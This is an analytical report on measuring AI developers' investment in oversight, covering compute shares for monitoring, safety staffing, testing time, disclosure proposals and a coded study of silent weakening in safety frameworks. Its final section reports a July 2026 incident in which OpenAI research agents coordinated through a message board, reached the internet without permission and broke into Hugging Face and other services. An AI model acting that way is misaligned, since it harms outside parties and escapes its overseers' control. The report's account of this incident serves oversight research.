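
The percentage also wouldn't show whether monitoring had expanded. If OpenAI monitored twice as much work at the same rate, it would use twice the resources for monitoring and could still report 20%. If its engineers made the investigators more efficient, the percentage would fall without any loss of protection.

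OpenAI's 20% and Anthropic's 6% are shares of different totals, so they don't show that OpenAI invests more than three times as much in oversight as Anthropic. One company could truthfully report both figures for the same week. For example, it might use 60 units of computing power for research and development, including 10 for inference under monitoring and 2 for the monitors. The monitors would then use 20% as much as the inference they monitor. If other safety research used 1.6 units, safety work would total 3.6 units, or 6% of the 60.

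Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for the monitoring. For now, the monitoring reduces either OpenAI's margins or the computing power available for other work. This counts against the idea that OpenAI treats the monitoring as a product feature, but the evidence is weak because the company can raise prices later without mentioning monitoring.

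### When the share falls and the amount rises

Developers' computing power is growing so fast that the share used for safety can easily fall while the amount rises. Suppose a developer's research computing power triples from 100 to 300 units over two years, while the safety share falls from 10% to 6%. The computing power used for safety then grows from 10 units to 18. If the price of a unit halves from $1 million to $500,000 over the same period, spending on that computing power falls from $10 million to $9 million.

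| Figure | Before | After | Verdict it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety computing power | 10 units | 18 units | Investment grew by 80% |
| Share of research computing power | 10% | 6% | Safety lost priority |
| Other research per unit of safety work | 9 units | 15.7 units | Safety work fell behind what it has to keep up with |
| Share of the 200 added units | – | 4% | New resources went overwhelmingly elsewhere |
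| Money spent on safety computing power | $10 million | $9 million | Investment fell by 10% |

A company's press office could cite the first row and a critic any of the others, and all of them would be correct. The absolute amount matters more for evaluations such as testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, because such a test takes about the same resources however much computing power the company owns. For monitoring, the ratio matters more because monitoring has to grow with the activity it covers.

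Suppose that half of the original 10 units went to evaluations that require a fixed amount and half to monitoring. After the tripling, the developer would need 5 units for the evaluations and 15 for the monitoring to maintain the same standard. It has 18, so it is 2 units short despite an 80% increase. The shortfall is larger if its models have become more dangerous and need harder tests.

The 4% is probably the most informative figure in the table about the managers' motives, since it reflects what they did with new resources. But it can't settle the question, because they may have cared little about safety or had few good safety projects that needed more chips.

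### The Superalignment pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date to the problem over the next four years.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Leike complained publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team's allocation had never come close to 20%.

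The pledge would have been hard to check in any case, because OpenAI did not publish how much computing power it had secured and the wording set no schedule. The company could have provided a quarter of the promised amount each year, or very little until the fourth year. So in May 2024 there was no agreed benchmark for judging whether OpenAI was behind, though dissolving the team made the promise much less credible.

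OpenAI's July 2023 pledge to safety work was a fixed amount of computing power, 20% of what the company had secured by then, though many people remember it as 20% of all OpenAI's computing power. If OpenAI had secured 100 units, the pledge would be worth 20 units in total, or 5 a year if spread evenly over four years. Once the company used 500 units a year, those 5 units would be 1% of its use. OpenAI's computing power did grow fast. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025 and a smaller share a year earlier, when the world total was also smaller. A company could keep a promise like this in full while safety work fell to a very small share of its computing use.

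### Staff

Most figures for safety staff come from former employees or recruitment posts. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that about 30 people at the company had once worked on the safety of very advanced AI and that departures had reduced this to about 16. The count depends on his view of who belonged to that group, and it would leave out many of the people who test products or build defences against misuse.

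That same month, members of Google DeepMind's safety team wrote that the team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% by that point in 2024. If both figures are right, the team nearly doubled in under two years. But growth rates don't show the team's original size, or whether the rest of the company grew faster.

The creation and closure of teams is easier to follow, and OpenAI has closed several. After Superalignment, it disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. Platformer reported that OpenAI broke up its Mission Alignment team of six or seven people in February 2026 and moved them elsewhere in the company. OpenAI described that as ordinary reorganisation, which may be true. If the members keep doing the same work under other managers, the headcount hasn't changed. But they may lose a leader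 who can ask for resources on their behalf, and the Superalignment team had trouble getting resources even with a co-founder in charge.

Job vacancies are just as hard to interpret. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to run the work behind its Preparedness Framework. Aleksander Madry, who first held the post, had moved to other work in July 2024. The advertisement might show that OpenAI was investing more, or that an important job had gone without a permanent head. An outsider would need to know how long the post had been empty, who had done the work in the meantime, and whether that person could delay a release.

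In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Anthropic's alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, gave a personal estimate of more than a 10% risk of extinction within a decade but judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also publicly resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports.

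Neither departure changes headcount much, but both are useful as testimony. Robinson's deserves some weight because the person who oversees a company's safety reports can compare them with what happened. This evidence is also one-sided, because people who think their employer is doing well rarely have reason to resign publicly. The number of angry departures also tends to rise as a company hires more people.

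AI is making headcounts less meaningful. OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In its March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI had raised their output about fourfold, and Anthropic suspected that even this was somewhat high.

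A safety team of ten with these tools may therefore do more than a team of twenty did in 2024. But the people building more capable models have the same tools. If both groups become four times as productive, and the safety team stays the same size while the other doubles, the amount of safety work still halves relative to the other group's work. Some oversight also needs human judgment. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can check it. It now also uses Claude to review proposed changes, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. The number of people who can investigate a warning may therefore still be a useful measure even when the total number of safety staff isn't.

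### Testing time

In April 2025 the Financial Times, which spoke to eight people familiar with the process, reported that OpenAI had sharply reduced the time it gave staff and outside groups to test new models. Testers of GPT-4, launched in 2023, had about six months, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities did not emerge until two months into testing. Some testers of o3, a model due out that month, had less than a week. The sources blamed competition and objected that some tests used earlier versions of a model rather than the one the public would get.

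OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. It also said its testers had used essentially the same versions as those it released. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Both accounts could be true. Automation can greatly shorten some testing. A set of 1,000 questions that takes two people a month to run and mark may take a computer an hour. Automation helps less when testers don't know what they are looking for, as with the abilities that took two months to find in GPT-4. So a shorter schedule is most worrying for red teaming and other open-ended work, which the Financial Times's figures don't separate from routine tests.

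Some support for the critics came a few days later, when o3 was released. METR, which had tested the model before launch, said it had done so in a relatively short time and with only simple supporting software. Such software can make a model look less capable than it is. METR's account is better evidence than an anonymous complaint because METR reported the limitation in its own published results.

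By August 2026 OpenAI was reporting a different measure of time, the delays to its own research. After its models broke into Hugging Face, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed the work case by case. OpenAI wrote on 18 August that a "significant number of workloads" were still paused and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. It said safety and alignment work would move to the new, more secure systems first.

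The two-week pause in reinforcement learning understates OpenAI's investment, because other work stopped for longer. But the chips didn't sit idle, so the pause may also overstate what OpenAI gave up. Constantin reports that after 7 August, OpenAI's allocation of chips to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while its allocation to other classes of model rose by 17.2%. If the total allocation stayed constant, Astra-class models had been using about 23% of it. OpenAI did sacrifice speed on its most dangerous model, but it got other research in return.

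Constantin also reported that Anthropic said at the time it had no need to pause. A developer would have less reason to pause if it already had adequate monitoring or if it hadn't noticed a problem, so the statement doesn't show that Anthropic invested less in oversight.

A delay before release can also include work other than testing. Astra came out 27 days after OpenAI decided that it might have reached the Critical level, but during that time engineers were also repairing safeguards and securing systems. To compare testing for two releases, we would need to know when testers got access, which version they had, how many people and how much computing power they could use, and whether managers received the results before setting the launch date.

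### What a usable disclosure would contain

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for better figures. It proposes slowing AI development by moving computing power away from capability research, which requires outsiders to be able to see where that power goes. Computing power is a sensible place to start. Anthropic, quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026), considers it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

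Under the proposal, a developer logs every job that runs on its chips. Each entry records the type of chip, the hours used and who ran the job. Entries for research jobs also include the code and datasets, and entries for monitoring jobs include a pointer to the work being monitored. The developer converts hours on different chips into a common unit and estimates how much computing power sat idle. AI and human reviewers sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that don't. The developer publishes the results about every two weeks, and an outside auditor checks them.

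Dean and Larsen give an invented result:

| Use | Share of all computing power |
|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Research that doesn't advance capabilities | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

A reader can use a table like this to calculate shares with different denominators. The 4% for other research is 5.9% of all research computing power, which happens to be close to Anthropic's figure. With the misuse classifiers included, protective work comes to 8% of the total. The pointers in the monitoring entries would also let an auditor calculate overhead the way OpenAI does, which the table alone does not allow. If two companies kept such logs, we could compare their figures.

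The published report would also include the method, the conversion rates between chips, an estimated error rate, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from the category that doesn't advance capabilities. The auditor would choose these projects at random, giving larger ones a higher chance of selection. The descriptions would help with the labelling problem, since readers could judge whether the projects labelled "safety" looked like safety work.

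Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could evade almost any limit on its research by using computing power that nobody effectively monitors. A company could also use unmonitored computing power to overstate the share it devotes to safety. The developer with 18 units of safety work out of 300 could leave 100 units of rented capacity out of the log and report 9% instead of 6%. Dean and Larsen think their basic method isn't robust enough against a company determined to mislead, and that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of all computing power, the error would be larger than the 4% for non-capability research in their example. Such an audit could catch a company that secretly continued a huge training programme, but it might not reliably detect a developer halving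 its evaluations.

Under the proposal, developers would publish the figures first in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial disclosures or under another law with serious penalties for false statements.

The proposal is about slowing capability research, so its categories need some changes before they can measure oversight. It counts evaluations, along with coding agents, as internal use of the company's models. Evaluations, red teaming and the monitoring of internal agents would each need a separate category. Developers would also need to report how many full-time people work on each activity, which senior posts are vacant and since when, and, for every release, the dates on which internal and external testers received the final version. When a developer changes a definition, it should recalculate the earlier figures so that readers can still tell whether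 investment in oversight has fallen.

Developers will object that some of this would help competitors. That concern has already limited one outside review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessors had a high level of access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe in a table which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

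Anthropic plans to go further by embedding evaluators from several organisations. They would have access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors and would track measures like the ones it published in September. It seems possible for a developer to report computing power without revealing to competitors how many chips it has. The developer could set its total for one quarter at 100 and report every later amount relative to that. Readers could then see, for example, oversight's share of computing power fall from 10% to 6% while the amount used for oversight rose from 10 to 18.

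## Reading revisions of safety frameworks

Outsiders can follow changes in safety frameworks more easily than changes in computing power or staff. Comparing two versions of a framework shows whether the developer now promises more or less oversight. The developer's own description of the revision shows how much of that change it pointed out to readers.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) makes this comparison for twelve revisions. Zhu collected 43 framework files from the twelve developers that METR lists, along with nine related documents such as compliance policies. Seven of the developers had published at least two versions. Each of the dataset's 710 rows covers one commitment that either was in an older version or first appears in a newer one.

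### Tracing each commitment

The method starts by listing every commitment in the older text. A sentence counts as a commitment if the developer says it will do, may do or intends to do something, or describes something as its regular practice. Definitions, descriptions of dangers and reports of past tests don't count.

The next step is to find the passage in the newer text that covers the same subject, even if it has a new number, position or wording. Each commitment then gets one of five codes:

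- Kept: it requires the same as before.
- Strengthened: it requires more, covers more or applies sooner.
- Weakened: it requires less, covers less or applies later. A commitment that is stronger in one respect and weaker in another also gets this code.
- Removed: nothing in the newer text takes its place.
- Moved: it survives only in another document or among non-binding recommendations.

A final search of the newer text finds commitments with no predecessor, which count as added.

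Every code except "kept" marks a material change, one that alters what a commitment requires. Zhu checks what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how binding it is, what the developer must disclose and what must follow from a test result. Renumbering a commitment, or rewording it without changing its force, isn't a material change.

Changing a single word can make a commitment much weaker. Zhu ranks "must" and "will" as the firmest wording, followed by "intend" and "aim", then "may" and "consider", and finally "recommend". In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that it would update a model's safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe enough) through red teaming. In version 3.0 it wrote that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary", which Zhu codes as weakened. Zhu also treats a list after "including" as part of the rule, so dropping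 an item is a material change, but treats a list after "for example" as only an illustration.

Readers need to check that they have the right files. Developers had changed the text of nine files in the collection without changing the version number. Most of the edits were trivial, such as corrected spelling. But by late March 2025 Meta had deleted a few words from its framework's statement of scope, so that it covered only models that exceed the frontier, not those that match it. Anyone comparing Meta's numbered versions would miss this. Saving dated copies helps, because old versions can also disappear. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of its separate compliance framework, so readers can't check its list of changes against them.

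### Checking the developer's own account

Some developers publish a redline, a copy of the text with every edit marked. Others publish an itemised changelog or describe the revision in an announcement. xAI has published no account of any of its four revisions.

Zhu classifies each material change by what someone who read only this account would learn about it. A change is announced if the reader would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. The account can also identify a specific group of commitments, as long as it gives the direction for all of them. A change is partly announced if the account identifies the commitment or its group but not the direction or substance of the change. A change is silent if the account identifies neither the commitment nor its group.

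For example, Meta announced in its changelog that it had weakened its response to models at the high-risk threshold from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Microsoft only partly announced its change. It used to promise a discussion of possible improvements to its framework every six months and now promises one at least every twelve. In its changelog, it mentions "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", but not that the discussions may now be half as frequent. OpenAI did not announce its change. In 2023 it promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing. By 2025 only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation remained, and none of the twelve items in its changelog covers the change.

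The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the developer's account does not identify. If *A* changes are announced, *P* partly announced and *S* silent, the total is *M* = *A* + *P* + *S*, and there are two versions of the rate:

strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

lenient rate = *S* / *M*

The strict rate counts a partly announced change as silent and the lenient rate doesn't, so the gap between them is *P*/*M*.

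### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. GovAI reports that Anthropic argued the level of catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do. Zhu traced 69 commitments from version 2.2. Anthropic weakened, removed or moved 56 of them, strengthened four and left nine unchanged. It also added 26 commitments, for a total of 86 material changes.

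The table shows how Zhu coded five of the old commitments.

| Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Outcome | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause training if a model reaches a set level of capability before the required security is in place | Delay as needed only while Anthropic has a significant lead over competitors | Weakened | Announced |
| Delete a model's weights in certain security situations | No equivalent | Removed | Announced |
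| Consider a full assessment due after a fourfold rise in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of other improvements | Publish a risk report every three to six months | Weakened | Partly announced |
| Keep a list of capabilities that may need stronger safeguards | No equivalent | Removed | Silent |
| Plan audits of the security programme, including tests by expert red teamers | A more general statement in the compliance framework | Moved | Silent |

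Of the 86 changes, Anthropic announced 28, partly announced 31 and was silent about 27. The strict rate is (27 + 31)/86, or 0.67, and the lenient rate is 27/86, or 0.31.

Some of these codes are debatable. For example, Anthropic did not mention deleting weights in its announcement. Zhu first coded that change as partly announced, then as announced, because Anthropic had explained that it was loosening its unilateral commitments as a group. Recoding one such row moves the strict rate by about one percentage point, so a few debatable rows make little difference. A different rule for group announcements could change the rate substantially.

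At more than 14,000 words, Anthropic's account of this revision was by far the longest in the study. It explained at length why the company was changing its policy but didn't list the commitments affected.

Anthropic published redlines, which show every edit, for five of the eight revisions in Zhu's list, but not for version 3.0, the largest revision Zhu traced. It has since provided redlines for versions 3.1 to 3.4. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current in early December.

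Zhu traced the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 separately to see how much a redline adds. The redline marked all five material changes among the 61 commitments. Without it, two of the five would have been silent under the strict standard and one under the lenient standard. Readers still had some work to do, because six of the 15 marked passages were purely editorial and Anthropic did not state the direction of two of the five changes anywhere.

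### Results for twelve revisions

The following table gives Zhu's results, with xAI's four revisions combined. The last column leaves out added commitments and counts removed and moved commitments as weakened.

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Share of changed commitments that weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
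| OpenAI trial version to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
| xAI, four revisions | 88 | – | – | 65% |

Across the eight revisions with an account, 252 of 392 material changes (64%) were silent under the strict standard and 118 (30%) under the lenient one. So for about a third of all changes, the developer named the subject but did not say how it had changed.

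These rates depend on how finely a coder divides the text, because splitting one commitment into three can turn one silent change into three. When Zhu grouped the changes into 170 sections and counted a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

The strict rate was 70% for accounts written as prose announcements and 61% for itemised changelogs. This difference could easily be chance, because 13% of the 56 ways to label three of the eight revisions as "prose" produce a gap at least that large. Rates tended to be lower where developers listed more items and were less closely related to the length of the account, but eight revisions are too few to measure either relationship well.

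#### Weaker or stronger?

Developers weakened, removed or moved a commitment in 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments, or 75%. The share stays between 67% and 78% whichever developer is left out, so Anthropic's large revisions don't explain it. Developers often removed numbers from their thresholds. Google DeepMind had described one danger level as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" and later replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It called the new definitions sharper in its announcement. xAI dropped a rule that a model had to be dishonest less than half the time on a particular test, and now uses criteria without that number.

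The 75% figure excludes 173 added commitments. With these included, weakenings make up 48% of all material changes. The first percentage shows what tends to happen when a developer changes an existing commitment, while the second also accounts for new ones. Meta's 2026 revision is the clearest case of a framework gaining commitments, with 57 additions and only 11 weakenings. Google DeepMind's revision from 3.0 to 3.1 had ten strengthenings, six weakenings and 11 additions. These two revisions are hard to reconcile with a steady decline across the industry.

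#### Which changes are silent?

Under the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu thinks this fits decoupling, since an organisation that wants to look careful would describe what it adds and say less about what it loosens. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide anything, because the people who write changelogs may just be most interested in the new parts.

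This result is weaker than the others. Under the lenient standard the difference almost disappears, at 33% for weakenings and 30% for strengthenings. So developers mention the subject of a change about as often for weakenings as for strengthenings, but are less likely to make clear what changed when it is a weakening. Zhu's test of the difference between 70% and 52% also treats every change as independent, although one team may have written the whole account of a revision. The difference is in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions, but four of the eight contain four strengthenings or fewer. If each revision were equally likely to show a difference in either direction, at least seven would show the same direction about 7% of the time.

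The rate of silence did not fall after January 2026, when California's law on such frameworks took effect. The strict rate was 60% for the three earlier revisions and 67% for the five later ones. These totals partly compare different companies, because Microsoft, Meta and Naver have traced revisions only in the later group. Of the two companies with revisions in both periods, Anthropic's rate rose from 56% to 67% and Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%.

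### How reliable the coding is

The study's most serious limit is that Zhu was the only human who coded the data. A Claude model did the first pass, quoting both texts for every row where a counterpart existed. Zhu checked 244 of the 710 rows individually and sampled 45 of the rest, which led to one correction.

The same model then coded all the rows three more times without seeing the earlier codes. These runs agreed well with each other but often disagreed with Zhu about whether a change was silent or partly announced. Zhu re-examined the 249 rows on which any run had disagreed with the existing codes, had new copies of the model recode those rows blind, and then changed the codes for another 37.

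This process lowered the strict rate only from 67% to 64%, but it lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, mostly because Zhu recoded silent changes as partly announced. The 30% figure depends heavily on how specific a developer's mention of a group of commitments has to be to count.

Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance:

*α* = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. In the blind coding of disputed rows, the coders agreed 93% of the time on whether a change was material, but alpha was only 0.43, because nearly all those rows were material and two careless coders would also have agreed on most of them.

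Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 rows. They agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material (0.94 and 1.00) and on what had happened to the commitment (0.92 each). Agreement on announcement status was only 0.59 and 0.60, below the 0.667 that Krippendorff considers the minimum for tentative conclusions. Most of these disagreements were about whether a change was announced or partly announced. The strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55% under the two models' codes and 58% under Zhu's. Both models also found that most changed commitments had weakened.

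The finding about weakening is therefore better supported than the exact silent revision rates. But all the coders were Claude models, made by one of the companies in the study, and they all applied rules that Zhu had written, so they could share a mistake. Zhu has released the texts, codes and instructions, so two people with no stake in the result could code the same 50 rows, which would be a much better check.

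Nobody has calculated the same rate for comparable documents, such as airlines' safety manuals or banks' risk policies, so we also don't know whether 64% is unusually high. And every commitment counts equally, so removing a promise to pause training has the same weight as holding a meeting less often.

### Scores taken at one moment

Most assessments of safety frameworks score a single version of each framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Scores on each criterion range from 0%, for a framework that has nothing on it, to 100%, for one that meets the highest possible standard. Vague wording such as "we may consider" lowers the score.

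The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on these groups. Its average of 34% was the highest overall score, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so developers could improve a great deal by adopting one another's practices.

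The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has a wider scope. Seven experts used 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026 to grade nine companies from A to F in six areas, including safety frameworks.

| Developer | Stelling and colleagues' score | Index grade for safety framework | New version in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | No |
| G42 | 24% | – | No |
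| Meta | 21% | C- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | Yes |
| Microsoft | 18% | – | Yes |
| Amazon | 18% | – | No |
| xAI | 16% | D | Yes |
| NVIDIA | 16% | – | No |
| Magic | 11% | – | No |
| Naver | 10% | – | Yes |
| Cohere | 8% | – | No |

The last column uses Zhu's list of versions, which ends in July 2026. Half of the twelve developers have replaced the text that Stelling and colleagues scored. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2. The company has since changed 60 of its 69 commitments, so the score shouldn't be used to judge its current policy. OpenAI's score may also go out of date soon, since Constantin reports that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026.

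The two assessments mostly agree on the order, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks and its evidence, and SaferAI produced the other scores. The institute's reviewers did assign their own grades and choose how to weigh the indicators. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third in SaferAI's ranking.

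Scores can reveal what a framework lacks, including gaps that comparing versions would miss because they were there from the start. For example, Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve developers had nothing on internal audits of their risk management, and that none promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

Scores are much less useful for detecting change. Anthropic's overall grade in the index was C+ in both winter 2025 and summer 2026, although version 3.0 came out in between. That grade averages six areas, so it can stay the same when one of them declines. A framework can also become weaker and still be the most detailed available. Anthropic has the best grade for its framework, even though one reviewer thought its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

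Small changes in grades also need checking. The index's text gives OpenAI an overall C+, the same as in winter, but its table gives a C and marks a decline. The table is probably right, because the underlying score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. Still, a decline this small is weak evidence about OpenAI's oversight.

### Promises and spending

Scores and comparisons of versions don't measure how much a developer invests in oversight, because the work can change while the framework stays the same. In August 2026, OpenAI expanded its monitoring and paused some of its training, but it didn't revise its Preparedness Framework until later. The version available that month dated from April 2025, apart from typographical corrections in June 2025, so comparing versions would not have shown either change.

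A developer can also promise work without doing it. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but Stelling and colleagues note that it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results.

Even a real weakening of a safety policy may not reduce the amount of assessment work. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic's schedule for full assessments depended partly on how fast its models improved. Under version 3.0, it promises a risk report every three to six months. The new rule could require fewer assessments than the old one when models improve very quickly, but at least as many when they improve slowly. To tell how spending changed, we would need to know how many assessments Anthropic carried out under each rule, and how many people and how much computing power each one took.

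Commitments can also disappear because the developer has met them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists one such goal. In February 2026 the company set itself a deadline of 1 January 2027 for an internal method of finding jailbreaks in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic reported that it had completed the goal on 6 October and removed it from the roadmap on 19 October. Someone who compared only the roadmap's text before and after that date would count the removal as a weakening, although Anthropic had built an automated red-teaming system and tested it against bug bounties that ran from April to September.

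This archive is more informative than most changelogs because it keeps the original wording of the goal, the deadline, the completion date and the reason for removal. It is still Anthropic's own account and doesn't give the cost of the system, but it shows which work to ask about and which months to check for the spending.

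## Checking the timing against dangerous test results and incidents

If developers invest in oversight because they have found a danger, a safeguard against that danger should follow soon after a bad test result or an incident. To check this, we need to know, for each episode, when the developer learned of the danger, when the safeguard took effect, what it cost, and whether it addressed the danger.

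The date a company learned of a danger is the hardest to establish. An engineer may see a warning weeks before anyone who can stop a training run hears about it, so both dates are worth recording. A long gap between them suggests that poor internal communication delayed the response. If managers knew of the warning and the safeguard still took weeks, they either chose to wait or needed the time to build it. The safeguard's date is the day it started working, not the day the company announced it.

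A safeguard's cost matters because a company can adopt a cheap one for show. It also matters whether the safeguard addresses the danger found, since a company that responds to a worrying biology test with a general statement of principles is probably responding to something other than the test.

A safeguard is a reaction if the developer adds it after the danger has appeared, and a precaution if it comes before. Precautions are harder to attribute to risk because there is no incident to compare their dates with. The best evidence that a precaution was a response to risk is a dated forecast in which the developer named the danger before building the safeguard.

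### Safeguards before proof of danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stronger set of protections called AI Safety Level 3. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed them, but according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had begun preparing them because it expected later models might need them.

Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections either, and applied them as a precaution. Its policy required them for any model that had reached a capability threshold or that Anthropic couldn't yet show was well below it. There was also some evidence of danger from testing. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post from the day of the release, cites a TIME article reporting that evaluators had found the model might help novices build biological weapons.

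The safeguards closely matched the danger. Anthropic added classifiers, separate models that read requests and replies and block a narrow range of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also used more than 100 security controls to make the model's weights harder to steal. One limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy the weights, which are very large. Anthropic described the extra computing the classifiers required as "moderate" and accepted that they would sometimes block legitimate questions.

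However, the version of its policy that Anthropic adopted that same month excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security had to stop. Anthropic therefore met its security standard partly by narrowing it, although this didn't affect the classifiers.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. It treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology under its Preparedness Framework, but acknowledged in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. However, in February 2025 it had forecast that its models would soon be able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

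In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. This ability had already appeared in testing, and Anthropic restricted access before ordinary customers could use the model. Anthropic gave up sales by doing so, though outsiders can't easily estimate how much they were worth. The restriction may have cost less than it seems, because a company short of chips might prefer a few large customers for a while.

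These three cases fit the risk explanation well, since each safeguard targeted a danger the developer had found or forecast. But all three safeguards took effect at a launch, when a developer also has a product and a reputation to protect. To separate the two motives, we need cases in which the danger came from models that were not on sale.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in is such a case, because the main culprit was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a set of exercises. Hundreds of agents that were supposed to work separately began to cooperate, reached the internet without permission and broke into outside systems, apparently to find answers to the exercises. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports break-ins at four services besides Hugging Face.

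The following table combines the unusually precise dates in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with those from the company's August announcement.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents' activity has crashed an internal service |
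| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, and agents regain internet access the same day |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its role |
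| Late July | OpenAI begins a two-week pause in some training |
| 7 August | OpenAI determines that Astra may have reached the Critical level |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces the pause and its new safeguards |

How quickly OpenAI responded depends on when we consider it to have learned of the danger. It responded within days if we count from 20 July, but took about eight weeks if we count from late May, and agents broke into another company in the meantime. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signs should have led to an earlier response. It also reports that the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July didn't know about the agents' message board or how significant it was, which resembles what Vaughan calls structural secrecy.

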